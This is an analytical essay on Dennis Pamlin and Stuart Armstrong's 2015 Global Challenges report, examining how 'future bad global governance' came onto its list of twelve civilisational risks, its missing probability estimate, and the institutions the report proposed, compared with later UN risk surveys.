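# Dennis Pamlin's Case That Bad Global Governance Is a Catastrophic Risk

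## The 2015 report and how bad governance came to be on its list

Global governance is how states, international organisations and others manage world affairs, or fail to. In February 2015 a foundation in Stockholm published a list of twelve risks that threaten human civilisation. The list included nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and artificial intelligence, and its last entry was "future bad global governance". This entry was included on the grounds that bad enough governance could itself be a catastrophe, for example as a global dictatorship, and would also make the other eleven risks harder to prevent or survive.

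The list comes from *Global Challenges* (2015), a report of about 200 pages by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, also titled "12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation". The Hungarian-Swedish businessman Laszlo Szombatfalvy founded its publisher, the Global Challenges Foundation, in 2012. The Foundation works to raise awareness of global catastrophic risks (risks of severe harm to people across the world) and to strengthen the governance that deals with them. Szombatfalvy had already written on these questions, and the report is based on his work, according to its credits.

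Pamlin came to the subject from environmental policy and business. According to his own short biography, he has a background in engineering, industrial economy and marketing, and was global policy adviser to the conservation organisation WWF from 1999 to 2009. There he started a trade and investment programme for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and led work with technology companies. From 2010 to 2013 he directed the Low Carbon Leaders Project under the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' scheme for responsible business. At the Foundation he was Executive Project Manager for Global Risks. His career shows in the report, where he hopes that catastrophic risks can become a "driver for innovation" and addresses investors and companies as well as governments.

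*This is How the World Ends* (2015), an article in Common Dreams, credited the report to researchers at Oxford University. That was true of Armstrong, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but Pamlin worked for the Foundation. On his own site, in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin gives his role as "author with Stuart Armstrong". The credits in *Global Challenges* are more exact. Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks under Pamlin's direction, and Pamlin managed the project and "himself wrote and edited the rest". Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, helped develop the methodology chapter.

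It is fair to call the whole case Pamlin's, since he directed the report. The framing, the definitions, the recommendations and the account of how governance affects the other risks are also his. But Armstrong wrote the account of bad governance as a catastrophe in itself, which is a good part of the reasoning about governance.

### Aims and definitions

Pamlin gives the report four goals: acknowledge, inspire, connect and deliver. He wants decision-makers to accept that there is a class of risks that could, at worst, end civilisation. He wants to show them people who are already reducing those risks. He also wants to bring together leaders from different sectors, particularly finance and security policy. Finally, he wants strategies that produce results, including "concrete steps towards a well-functioning global governance system". He uses global governance to mean the way people organise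 themselves at every level, from the local to the global, rather than a world government. Armstrong's chapter uses the World Health Organization's narrower definition, which covers states and regional and international organisations.

Better governance was therefore both an aim of the project and the remedy for one of its findings. That is a good reason to look closely at how bad governance got onto the list, though it doesn't prove bias.

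Pamlin starts from the usual formula, in which risk is probability multiplied by impact, and argues that people who use it tend to leave out the least likely outcomes, however terrible. Researchers who work with a 95% confidence interval often ignore anything outside it, and he complains that most reports on climate impacts omit warming beyond five or six degrees from their tables. He wants a separate category for these extreme outcomes, defined by "infinite impact", which means that either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers.

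Pamlin uses "infinite" here because the calculations stop being useful, not in its mathematical sense. He gives an example. Suppose humanity lasts another 50 million years, with 6 billion people alive at a time, each living 100 years. That makes 500,000 generations and 3 quadrillion lives. At $28 million a life, a figure he takes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, losing all of them would cost about $84 sextillion, or 84 followed by 21 zeros (Pamlin prints 86). Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is of little use with a number this large, and standard discounting, which gives less weight to losses further in the future, reduces it to almost nothing. Society also can't learn by trial and error from an event that nobody survives.

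Pamlin concedes that none of the twelve risks is likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot. He therefore uses a lower test, the "infinite threshold", which is a level of damage that could start a chain of events leading first to a collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact. He defines collapse as a drastic, worldwide and lasting fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity.

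Experts consulted for the report suggested a damage threshold of two billion people dying fairly quickly, more than a quarter of everyone then alive. For comparison, Pamlin puts the death toll of the Second World War at 40 to 71 million. He calls the two billion figure tentative, and adds in his endnotes that it is not exact, that deaths are only one factor, and that different risks probably have very different thresholds.

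He also applies the criterion inconsistently. In the pages on excluded risks, it becomes two billion people "negatively affected", with no mention of death. The change hardly matters for an asteroid strike, but it matters a great deal for governance, because a world dictatorship could harm two billion people, or everybody, while killing far fewer.

A lasting dictatorship also fits awkwardly into the definition of infinite impact, since it might leave both population and social complexity intact. It would fit better in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older category of "existential risk," which inspired Pamlin's and includes the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. But Pamlin describes his category as a subset of Bostrom's, limited to risks that people can do something about.

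### From the literature to the list

Pamlin, Armstrong and Baum developed the selection method together. It combined a review of the literature, a review of organisations, and expert workshops. Pamlin calls this triangulation, since each part is meant to check the others.

Baum led the literature review. The reviewers searched academic databases for phrases such as "global catastrophe" and "human extinction", then followed up the references in the leading works, which gave them a bibliography of 178 entries. They identified 40 publications in it that surveyed at least three global challenges and were able to obtain 22 of them. They also went through ten annual Global Risks Reports from the World Economic Forum, which they counted as a single source. They drew up a list of 34 challenges and read each publication for mentions of them.

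Climate change appeared in 21 of the surveys, the most of any challenge, ahead of nuclear war with 18 and pandemics with 17. "Government failure" appeared in 8, more than a third of the surveys, which tied it with exploding stars and placed it behind thirteen other challenges.

The reviewers counted mentions generously, so a general discussion of nuclear weapons qualified as a mention of nuclear war. The charts therefore measure how often writers on catastrophe bring up a subject, not how bad they think it could get.

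For the second part of the review, the reviewers narrowed 180 organisations down to 19 that worked on several global challenges at once, then coded their websites in the same way. Government failure was more prominent here than in the first part. One chart shows that 7 organisations listed it and a second chart of the same data shows 6, compared with 13 each for climate change and nuclear war. On either count, it was among the ten most common concerns.

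The review of organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Pamlin notes that most of the organisations did not explain how they had chosen their challenges. The 19 also included Armstrong's institute, Baum's institute and the World Economic Forum, whose reports were already in the literature count, so the two reviews agree partly because they draw on the same people.

The workshops took place on consecutive days in January 2014. Seventeen people, mostly researchers on catastrophic risk, attended the one at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and six, mostly from finance, attended the one at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. Participants kept everything on the draft list and added only global system collapse, meaning a worldwide economic or social breakdown, so bad governance was not their idea. The Oxford agenda already included "policy challenges", which shared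 a half-hour slot with natural hazards under the question of how to deal with challenges "that are different". Current and emerging challenges had an hour each.

What turned candidates into entries was a set of filters. A risk had to be capable of reaching the infinite threshold, and people had to be able to change either its probability or its impact. The authors excluded a candidate for one or more of three reasons:

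- Its impact was too limited, as with tsunamis and chemical pollution.
- Nobody could do anything useful about it, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst.
- Another entry already covered it, as with dangerous physics experiments, which went under "unknown consequences".

These filters shaped the list far more than the number of mentions did. Biodiversity loss had 15 mentions in the surveys and resource depletion had 13, but neither got its own entry, while government failure got one with only 8. The authors reasoned that conflict over resources would not threaten humanity on a large scale without a system collapse or a "governance disaster", their term for a catastrophe caused almost entirely by bad policy. They treated the "moral collapse of humanity" similarly, moving parts of it, including global totalitarianism and enduring poverty, under governance. The twelfth entry is therefore partly a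 catch-all for problems that had no other place on the list.

The reviewers counted "government failure", but the list includes "future bad global governance", and the methodology chapter does not explain the change. The two are not obviously the same. A government can fail in one country while the rest of the world carries on, and Pamlin himself cites "governmental failure" as the sort of risk that the World Economic Forum picks up because it could happen within five years. Elsewhere he says the list consists of risks for which peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact. Governance does not meet that standard, because the report gives no probability estimate for it. The reviews do support the modest conclusion that people who study catastrophes often worry about governments failing. The authors relied on their own judgement to go from that worry to a threat to civilisation.

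### A category with one member

Pamlin sorts the twelve risks into four categories.

| Category | What the risks have in common | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Decisions today could lead directly to an infinite impact | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, global pandemic, ecological catastrophe, global system collapse |
| Exogenous | People cannot at present change the probability, but can change the impact | Major asteroid impact, super-volcano |
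| Emerging | The technology was not yet a severe threat in 2015 but probably soon would be | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences |
| Global policy | The harm comes from an inferior or destructive system of global governance | Future bad global governance |

Governance stands alone because Pamlin considers it a different kind of risk. People might ask a global system to deal with the other eleven, and he worries about what that system could become in the process. He writes that well-meant action against other risks could lead to forms of governance "with destructive impact". He gives no example at this point, but suppose that states, frightened by an engineered virus, gave a central body the power to watch every laboratory and every traveller. This might well stop the next outbreak, but the body might also keep its powers afterwards and use them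 for something else.

This is the most distinctive idea in Pamlin's half of the argument, and it partly conflicts with his own programme. If reducing the other risks requires stronger global governance, that governance carries a risk of its own, which may grow as governance gets stronger. Giving governance its own category at least makes that danger visible to readers.

Pamlin's wording of the category varies. In the executive summary, the threat is that future governance "resorts to destructive policies" in response to the other risks. In the chapter on the report's structure, these policies are only "possibly" a response to those risks. His final list also includes governance that is merely "inferior". This wider definition doesn't fit well with the word "future" in the entry's name, because the world's current system may already be inferior. Szombatfalvy complains in the preface that no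 global body can make the decisions these risks require. Armstrong's chapter uses the wider definition, counting both active harm and a failure to solve solvable problems as governance disasters.

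## Bad governance as a catastrophe in itself and as a cause of others

Armstrong's example of a governance disaster caused by failing to solve a solvable problem is lasting absolute poverty, since effective ways of reducing poverty already exist. His example of one caused by active harm is a global totalitarian state. He thinks the two may be morally close, because many value systems do not distinguish between action and inaction. By those values, a world system that did nothing to help people flourish would be "almost as pernicious" as one that stopped them.

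Poverty, though, is less convincing as a catastrophe than a global totalitarian state. It was falling when the report came out. Armstrong notes that 18 of the 22 countries in one Oxford analysis had reduced it significantly. Pamlin's World Bank figures imply that the number of people in extreme poverty would fall from 1.2 billion in 2010 to 690 million in 2020 if the Bank met its target. Pamlin warns that the trend could reverse, and cites estimates for 2030 that range from almost nobody to nearly 20% of people. But an infinite impact is irreversible, and countries do escape from poverty. It is less clear that anyone could escape from a totalitarian state that covered the whole world.

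Pamlin's executive summary first defines the risk more narrowly, as governments adopting destructive policies in response to other risks. This definition would exclude lasting poverty. It would include a world dictatorship that people set up to stop a pandemic, but not one that grew out of ordinary ambition. Ten pages later, the same summary gives Armstrong's wider definition, which includes poverty.

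### From bad policy to mass death or lasting repression

Armstrong draws a diagram of the causes and effects of governance disasters, with twenty short notes. It includes conditions such as global poverty, instability and new technology, and outcomes such as mass casualties, the collapse of civilisation and extinction.

Armstrong calls a collapse of the world system the most direct way for a governance disaster to kill large numbers of people. Poverty adds to global instability, which makes it more likely that important problems go unsolved and that worse systems of governance take hold. Global decisions can then disrupt the world's politics and economy, and the system may break down, for instance in a revolution. The politics that follow partly determine whether civilisation itself collapses.

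Lasting repression can occur without a breakdown. A group might try to build a world dictatorship out of self-interest or a sincere belief that it is the best way to run the world. Sensors and mass surveillance would help it rule. Armstrong cites Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency as evidence that discreet mass surveillance was already possible. A bad global system might also resist reform, so the harm could last a long time even if few people died.

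He names five factors that matter for estimating the probabilities:

1. How people weigh policy failures that kill nobody against possible deaths.
2. Whether poor governance leads to a collapse of the world system.
3. How mass surveillance and other new technology affect governance.
4. Whether new systems of governance appear.
5. Whether somebody ends up building a world dictatorship.

This list would be hard to turn into a probability. How to weigh poverty against deaths is a question of values, which data can't settle. New systems of governance could be much better or much worse than the present one, as Armstrong says. The collapse of the world system is the only factor that leads directly to mass death, and "global system collapse" already has its own entry among the twelve risks. Climate change, another entry, also appears in the governance diagram as a problem that needs a global solution.

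Bad governance is also difficult to prevent. Armstrong points out that most efforts to reduce risks are themselves governance decisions, so a badly governed world would have to rely on the institutions that were failing it. His one concrete suggestion is wider recognition of human rights, which might keep governance from developing in some of the worst directions.

### Effects on the other eleven risks

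In his chapter on how the risks relate to one another, Pamlin also claims that every other risk makes governance disasters worse, and that governance disasters can "exacerbate" every other risk. He gives no figure for the size of the effect. He explains how bad governance would worsen three of the risks: climate change, nuclear war and global system collapse.

Climate change is the most straightforward of these, because countries that fail to coordinate do not cut their emissions enough. Armstrong's pages on climate also describe effects of warming, such as forced migration and political instability in vulnerable countries, that could make agreement even harder. They also discuss a popular proposal to cool the planet by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. This might help some countries and harm others, which could cause political conflict, and it would work only for as long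 as somebody kept doing it. If a political breakdown ended the project, the postponed warming would happen much faster.

The philosopher Toby Ord offers some support for the link between coordination and risk. He writes that humanity's response to climate change has already lowered the risk by bringing emissions below what they would have been under business as usual. He distinguishes this from a risk estimate falling only because scientists learn that the climate is less sensitive than they feared. Pamlin's claim depends on the first kind of change, in which governance alters the danger itself.

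Pamlin says that governance disasters would stoke conflict between nuclear powers. The report's key factors for the risk of nuclear war include relations between those powers and the success of disarmament, so policy affects the risk. But Pamlin also says that his nuclear probabilities depend largely on inadvertent escalation. Good relations would not prevent a false alarm, though they might affect how a leader reacted to one.

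The argument becomes nearly circular with global system collapse. Pamlin says that bad governance weakens the world's response to systemic risks, which are failures that spread from one part of a network to the rest. But a collapse of the world system is also Armstrong's main route from bad governance to mass death. Governance is also not unique in its links to other risks, since Pamlin says much the same about system collapse: every risk makes it worse, and a collapsed system is more vulnerable to every risk.

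"All" may be too strong for the remaining risks. Governments can affect whether people spot an asteroid, whether they can deflect it and how well they cope if it hits, for example, but not whether it is on its way.

Armstrong also qualifies the claim for artificial intelligence. Coordination clearly helps, he writes, if many AI systems of different abilities develop side by side. But if the first group to build a powerful AI gains a decisive lead, that group's decisions matter more than the international environment. Even then, agreements made before anyone has won could still matter a great deal. Armstrong's chapter describes *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. Without enforceable agreements, each team takes more risk than it would like. The teams in the model are also safer when they know less about one another's progress,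 so not every kind of openness helps.

The evidence for the general claim that other risks worsen governance is thin. Pamlin cites two reviews of psychological research, one on groupthink and one on group performance and decision-making. This research is relevant, but how groups make decisions is weak evidence of how states would behave after a pandemic that had killed two billion people.

The claim that bad governance worsens other risks could also become true by definition. If bad governance means failing to solve solvable problems, it will go with worse climate change because unsolved climate change is part of what makes the governance bad. Armstrong uses the term about this broadly when he suggests that a general lack of attention to existential risks could count as a governance disaster in itself. A testable version would describe governance without mentioning its results. For example,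 one could compare the risk with and without penalties in an emissions treaty, or with and without nuclear powers inspecting one another's arsenals.

### The missing probability

Pamlin estimates a probability for most of the twelve risks. He puts the chance of reaching the infinite threshold within a century at 5% each for nuclear war and a global pandemic. He lists the probabilities for bad governance as "not available", both for reaching the threshold and for infinite impact.

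Pamlin explains that there is very little relevant data for estimating the likelihood of bad global governance, and Armstrong adds that long-term political predictions are of doubtful validity and prone to strong biases. Pamlin says a failed system at the global level would take "something extraordinary", because nations will do almost anything to defend their sovereignty. But he says it becomes more likely the longer the world puts off dealing with the other risks, since serious damage would leave less time for reflection and would probably increase polarisation.

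Pamlin's requirement of peer-reviewed estimates would rule out governance, but he did not apply it very strictly to other risks. He describes the figures for AI as "guesstimates by interested experts", and his 5% for "unknown consequences" also rests on experts' best guesses.

By that standard, a figure for part of the governance risk did exist. Armstrong's endnotes cite "The totalitarian threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. The figure for the coming century would be lower if Caplan is right that world government is likely to take centuries to emerge.

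Caplan admits that his number involves guesswork. It is also for a long tyranny rather than two billion deaths, so Pamlin could not have copied it into his chart unchanged. Armstrong concedes that it is "not impartially obvious" how to rank poverty and totalitarianism against billions of casualties. He supposes people in countries with stronger "survival" values would be more willing to accept a dictatorship in exchange for fewer deaths.

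Governance can belong on the same list as asteroids, because estimating the chances separately doesn't require a common scale. An assessor could give one probability for a world tyranny lasting a century and another for two billion deaths from a breakdown of the world system, and leave readers to weigh them. Caplan makes the related point that rough estimates in social science are a poor reason to take social disasters less seriously than physical ones.

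### Counting the same deaths twice

Adding even a good estimate for governance to the other estimates would cause trouble. Suppose, for example, that governance over the next century is equally likely to be good or bad, and that nuclear war and a pandemic each have a 2.5% chance under good governance and a 7.5% chance under bad governance. Suppose also that the two disasters are independent for a given quality of governance. These assumptions are invented, and only the 5% average for each disaster comes from Pamlin.

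| | Good governance | Bad governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Global pandemic | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| At least one of them | 4.9% | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Both | 0.06% | 0.56% | 0.31% |

The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%, under good governance, and 1 − 0.925², or 14.4%, under bad governance. Bad governance therefore nearly triples that chance, and it makes it nine times as likely that both disasters happen. Yet the probability of each disaster still averages 5%. Pamlin's figures already include the extra danger, because a forecast for the next century has to allow for both good and bad governance. Adding a separate figure for the wars and pandemics that bad governance causes would count those disasters twice.

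A more useful number is how far the total would fall if governance were certain to be good. In the example, it falls from 9.7% to 4.9%. The size of that drop depends entirely on the invented inputs, but the method would work with real ones.

Pamlin's chart sets the probabilities side by side without adding them up, so the double counting is more an error readers might make than one he made. It also affects only part of the governance entry, because a world dictatorship could do terrible harm without a war or a pandemic, and no other entry covers it.

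Later writers separate catastrophes from their causes more neatly. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises the chance of other catastrophes, and war between great powers is the standard example. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours distinguishes the direct risk from war from its effect on other risks. Its profile *Great power conflict* estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. It also treats lasting tyranny as a separate problem in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which refers readers to both Caplan and Ord. Governance would fit this scheme well, with a long-lived world tyranny listed as a catastrophe and failures of coordination as a risk factor.

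### Whether more coordination is safer

Separating the two effects leaves a harder problem. In the first note to his diagram, Armstrong points out that countries need global coordination to build either a good or a bad system of governance.

Caplan takes this worry furthest. He notes that Nazi Germany fell to military defeat, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed after their dictators died and less committed leaders took over. Caplan thinks this happened mainly because officials could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the world to prevent this, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no freer neighbours and no rivals.

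Caplan therefore ranks the dangers differently from Armstrong. He thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong a dictatorship, because existing methods already kept the public in check and the real threat came from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen those sceptics out, and about life-extension technology that could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. But political unification worries him most. He puts the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. The history of a few regimes is thin evidence for so large a difference, and Caplan himself says that the small number of cases is the main obstacle to an answer.

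Caplan agrees with Pamlin that tyranny can worsen other risks. People in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. But Caplan also points out, as Pamlin does not, that totalitarian states can be very good at tasks that need only force and resources, as the Soviet Union was when it built nuclear weapons. Such a state is less likely to see a disaster coming, but may be better equipped to deal with one that it takes seriously. Bad governance might therefore reduce some risks, whereas Pamlin says it increases "all" of them.

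Caplan warns people who want the world to unite against catastrophe that "unification itself is the greater threat", but he does not seem to find the threat pressing. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated the estimate and the warning, then said he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, disagreed with Caplan in correspondence, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, no free country would be left to act as a safety valve.

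Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" strengthens the case for powerful global institutions. Under this hypothesis, some future invention could make civilisation very easy to destroy, for instance a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. Cooperation among most countries would not be enough against such a weapon. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom as saying that surveillance and global governance would protect against "a wide spectrum of civilizational vulnerabilities". He thinks the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and the commenter notes that he also discusses the drawbacks.

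The disagreement depends on whether the world is more likely to face a technology that only a very strong authority could contain or to see such an authority decay into tyranny. Nobody has good evidence on either. Pamlin can reply that he wants better global governance, not a world government, and that Caplan's 25% applies only to a world with a single country. Treaties and shared warning systems leave independent countries in place, so people can still make the comparisons between countries that undermined earlier dictatorships. But Caplan thinks global governance could grow into world government. He imagines that a global environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and could in time become a political union. By his argument, the safety of a global institution depends on how much power it takes from its members and whether they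 can still leave.

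## The institutions the report recommended

Pamlin's closing chapter proposes nothing as powerful as a world government. He lists ten areas of work that could reduce the immediate threats and also contribute to a future system of global governance:

1. Leadership networks for global challenges.
2. Better risk assessments.
3. Early warning systems.
4. Tools for visualising complex systems.
5. Recognition for early movers, the governments, companies and others already reducing these risks.
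6. Use of the whole probability distribution, including the unlikely outcomes.
7. More focus on the probability of extreme events.
8. Better language for describing extreme risks.
9. A Global Risk and Opportunity Indicator.
10. A possible Global Risk Organisation, or GRO.

Several of these are about how people think and talk about risk, not who has authority to act on it. For instance, Pamlin objects that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. A 10% chance that somebody will turn up to a lecture is low, he writes, but most people would call a 10% chance of a plane crash extremely high. He suggests that the IPCC consider giving only numbers, at least in its summaries for policymakers.

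### Networks, warnings and an indicator

The leadership networks would bring together governments, large companies, charities and researchers. Pamlin particularly wants networks that combine finance experts, security policy experts, lawyers who know international law and global risks, and people with solutions to offer. The networks would plan for several risks at once and draw up a roadmap to his long-term goal, a "transparent and democratic global governance system".

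It makes sense to involve finance and security because people in both fields already have methods for dealing with rare, extreme events. It is less clear how the networks would lead to democracy. Pamlin wants them to be open, and suggests wiki-style collaboration and Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse the work. But editing documents would not give the public the power to remove the people in charge, and he does not explain how the public would get that power.

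Pamlin's early warning system would use sensors, smartphones and large data sets to track several risks together. It would also track decisions, investments and changes in the law that seem likely to raise or lower a risk. An ordinary system might detect a cluster of infections, whereas this one could also issue a warning when a government closed its disease laboratories. This would give people more time to respond, but governments could dispute the warnings, because the claim that a new law makes a catastrophe more likely depends on a forecast. Pamlin adds that the system would need a lot of research into infinite thresholds.

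The Global Risk and Opportunity Indicator would be part of the UN system. It would track each risk and the links between risks, with sub-indicators for different areas. Pamlin also wants it to show who is responsible for raising or lowering a risk, who would suffer the consequences and who would benefit. For climate change, it could show that the countries with the highest emissions are often not the ones in the most danger.

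Placing the indicator in the UN would give it standing, but the governments it embarrassed would be UN members with influence over its budget and methods. Bad governance, the twelfth risk on Pamlin's list, would also be hard to include in the indicator because he has no probability for it.

### The Global Risk Organisation

Pamlin proposes the GRO because no international body was coordinating work on risks with a potentially infinite impact. He names four tasks that would benefit from coordination: estimating probabilities, providing early warning, coordinating solutions and developing the law.

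A single body could also study how the risks affect one another. Pamlin's chapter on trends shows why this matters. He advises climate planners to assume that poverty will fall, because richer people cause more emissions. But he advises pandemic planners to assume that it might not, because poor people are more likely to catch infections and often lack basic health care. Each assumption is the cautious one for its own risk, so an organisation responsible for both risks would have to prepare for both futures.

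The first step would be much smaller. A centre for global risks and opportunities would gather knowledge and draft proposals, with "no mandate to implement any solutions". In an endnote, Pamlin credits Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) with describing the key elements of such a centre.

Pamlin asks only that people "explore the possibility" of a GRO, and does not set out its membership, funding or voting rules. He also does not say whether "legal development" means drafting treaties for states to accept or making rules that bind them. The distinction matters because a GRO that made binding rules, rather than acting as a well-connected research institute that drafts treaties, could itself become part of a bad system of governance.

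### How the system might handle a pandemic

Pamlin points out that every feature of an extremely devastating disease already exists in nature, though in different diseases: Ebola is essentially incurable, rabies nearly always kills, the common cold spreads very easily and HIV has a long incubation period. A new virus that combined the last two features with a high death rate could be extremely devastating.

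Before any outbreak, the centre would estimate the probability of pandemics of every size, including the worst. It might also examine trade policy. Pamlin cites an argument that governments could make a major pandemic more likely by encouraging trade while investing in equipment that scans only for known diseases. The early warning system could flag that policy, and the indicator could show that traders gain from it while people without health care face much of the danger. Each government would still decide whether to change its policy.

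Once the virus appeared, the warning system would look for unusual clusters of illness. It would have to work quickly, because infected people could travel for weeks before they felt ill. But the data would have to come from national hospitals and laboratories, and a government that feared travel bans might delay sending it.

The leadership networks could then help organise a response. Financiers could raise money for vaccine factories, security officials could plan for disruption, lawyers could draft agreements on sharing doses, and manufacturers could start production. The GRO would try to coordinate these efforts, perhaps by proposing which countries should get the first doses. States would still control their borders, health budgets and exports of vaccines made on their territory, so the system would depend most on their cooperation when it needed them to give something up.

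### Whether advice can overcome self-interest

An invented example shows how much an advisory body could achieve. Suppose a country discovers an outbreak. Reporting it early would cost the country $10 billion in lost trade and tourism but prevent $100 billion of damage worldwide, $5 billion of it at home. The world as a whole would gain a net $90 billion from the report, but the country would lose a net $5 billion.

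Better information would not solve this problem, because a selfish government that knew all these figures would still keep quiet. Only compensation or a penalty of more than $5 billion would make it speak up. The centre could propose either, but it could not pay the compensation or impose the penalty.

If the government has misjudged its own interests and the outbreak would actually do $15 billion of damage at home, the country would gain $5 billion by reporting it. Good advice might then be enough to persuade the government to report. Governments may make this mistake quite often if, as Pamlin argues, they tend to ignore the worst outcomes.

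States are also more likely to accept an advisory body as a first step, since it takes no power from them, and it would be less dangerous if it went wrong. It could have proposals ready for the period after a disaster, when governments are willing to act but have little time to think. The IPCC is a partial precedent, because it assesses the evidence on climate change and leaves the decisions to governments. It has given them a common account of the problem, but it can't make any of them cut emissions. An advisory centre would have the same limitation, and would not be the global decision-making body that Szombatfalvy wanted.

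### What the UN's risk surveys measure

The UN now produces something similar to part of Pamlin's indicator. It published its first Global Risk Report, dated 2024, in July 2025, according to *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. More than 1,100 people from governments, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries answered the survey behind the report. The UN chose its 28 risks from more than 100 candidates, after reviewing over 40 other risk reports and consulting national and international institutions.

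Respondents judged how likely and how severe each risk was, and the UN combined their answers into an importance score. They also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk, and the average of these three ratings was its preparedness score. Eleven risks scored high on importance and low on preparedness, including disinformation, a new pandemic and harm from AI.

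The results give some support to the doubts about a purely advisory centre. When the United Nations asked what prevents better management of risks, respondents most often mentioned weak governance or coordination (1,568 times across the 28 risks), followed by a lack of political consensus (1,388). Wrong priorities had 871 mentions and inadequate data 823. A centre that gathers knowledge could help directly with priorities and data, but much less with consensus.

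Respondents also thought institutions were already better at identifying risks (an average score of 4.7) than at reducing or mitigating them (4.1 each). But identification scored only 4.3 for a new pandemic and 4.2 for AI, so a centre might be more useful for these risks than for climate change, which scored 5.5.

The survey also listed a governance risk, the collapse of multilateral institutions. Respondents ranked it 27th of 28 for importance, ahead of only dangerous events in space. Although they saw weak governance as the main obstacle to dealing with other risks, they did not see the collapse of institutions as a leading danger in itself. The ranking is only a rough test of the twelfth risk, because that risk also includes a world dictatorship, in which institutions would be far too strong.

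The second report came out on 15 September 2026. It surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and covered the same number of risks as the first report. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reported that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk. About 36% expected it within a year and 76% within seven years. AI and other new technologies ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness.

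The United Nations still lists inaction on climate change as the most important of the 28 risks, so the headline of allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) overstates the finding. War is the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, links to other risks and lack of institutional preparedness, according to 吳 (2026), in *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險 36%憂「一年內波及」*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The article also quotes the preface by UN Secretary-General Guterres, who writes that people now see the institutions meant to respond as less able to act.

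Pamlin would call these surveys risk perception, not risk assessment. He drew the distinction in 2015 when discussing a survey by the World Economic Forum, which asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of risks from 1 to 4 without defining the numbers. He thought such surveys were useful mainly for tracking how opinions change. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* still relies on a perception survey, now with over 1,300 experts and 33 risks.

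If 36% of respondents to the UN's survey expect a large-scale war within a year, that does not mean the probability of one is 36%. They could all be wrong, or they could disagree about what counts as a large-scale war.

Between the surveys, new pandemics and biological risks fell more in perceived importance than any other risk, which the United Nations connects with the six years that have passed since Covid-19 began. People's attention has moved elsewhere, but a new virus is no less likely. Pamlin notes that perceptions can change the real probability by influencing what people decide to do. If governments respond to the lower ranking by spending less on preparation, the danger could grow.

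In its first report, the UN calls technical assessments important but argues that perceptions determine which policies people will support. That is a fair reason to survey perceptions, but the survey cannot replace Pamlin's indicator, which would need probability estimates and an account of who causes each risk and who benefits from it.

### Other parts of the proposal today

Some existing work comes closer to the GRO's other tasks. Along with the first survey, the Secretary-General promised procedures by December 2025 for how the UN system anticipates and responds to complex global shocks, as IISD reported. These procedures would help with early warning and coordination, but they would apply to UN agencies and not to member states. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not make policy. The panel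 is much like Pamlin's advisory centre, except that it covers only one risk.

A Global Catastrophic Risk Index now exists outside the UN and was last published in 2025. Its publisher mentions it in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Governance Forum's article about the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report. The index is named similarly to Pamlin's indicator, but it lacks the official place in the UN system that he wanted.

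On his web page about the 2015 report, Pamlin still writes that there is "no coordinated approach" to these risks. He took that sentence from the original executive summary, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks of the newer efforts. The page describes no later work on the indicator or the GRO.

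## How the Global Challenges Foundation pursued governance reform after 2015

Szombatfalvy worried about how the world makes decisions well before Pamlin's report came out. He was born in Budapest in 1927, fled to Sweden in 1956 and became a very successful investor. In 2009 he published *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, about the worst threats to humanity and the opportunities for overcoming them. In 2012 he gave 500 million Swedish kronor to create the Foundation, partly to stimulate discussion of better and fairer ways to manage global risks, according to its web page *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*.

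In his preface to the 2015 report, Szombatfalvy gives two reasons why governments do so little about these risks. Scientists and journalists concentrate on the most likely outcomes, so politicians never discuss what probability of a catastrophe would be acceptable. The risks also require global decisions that no existing body can make. He regrets that there is no working global legal system either, but leaves open whether a better decision-making system would need one.

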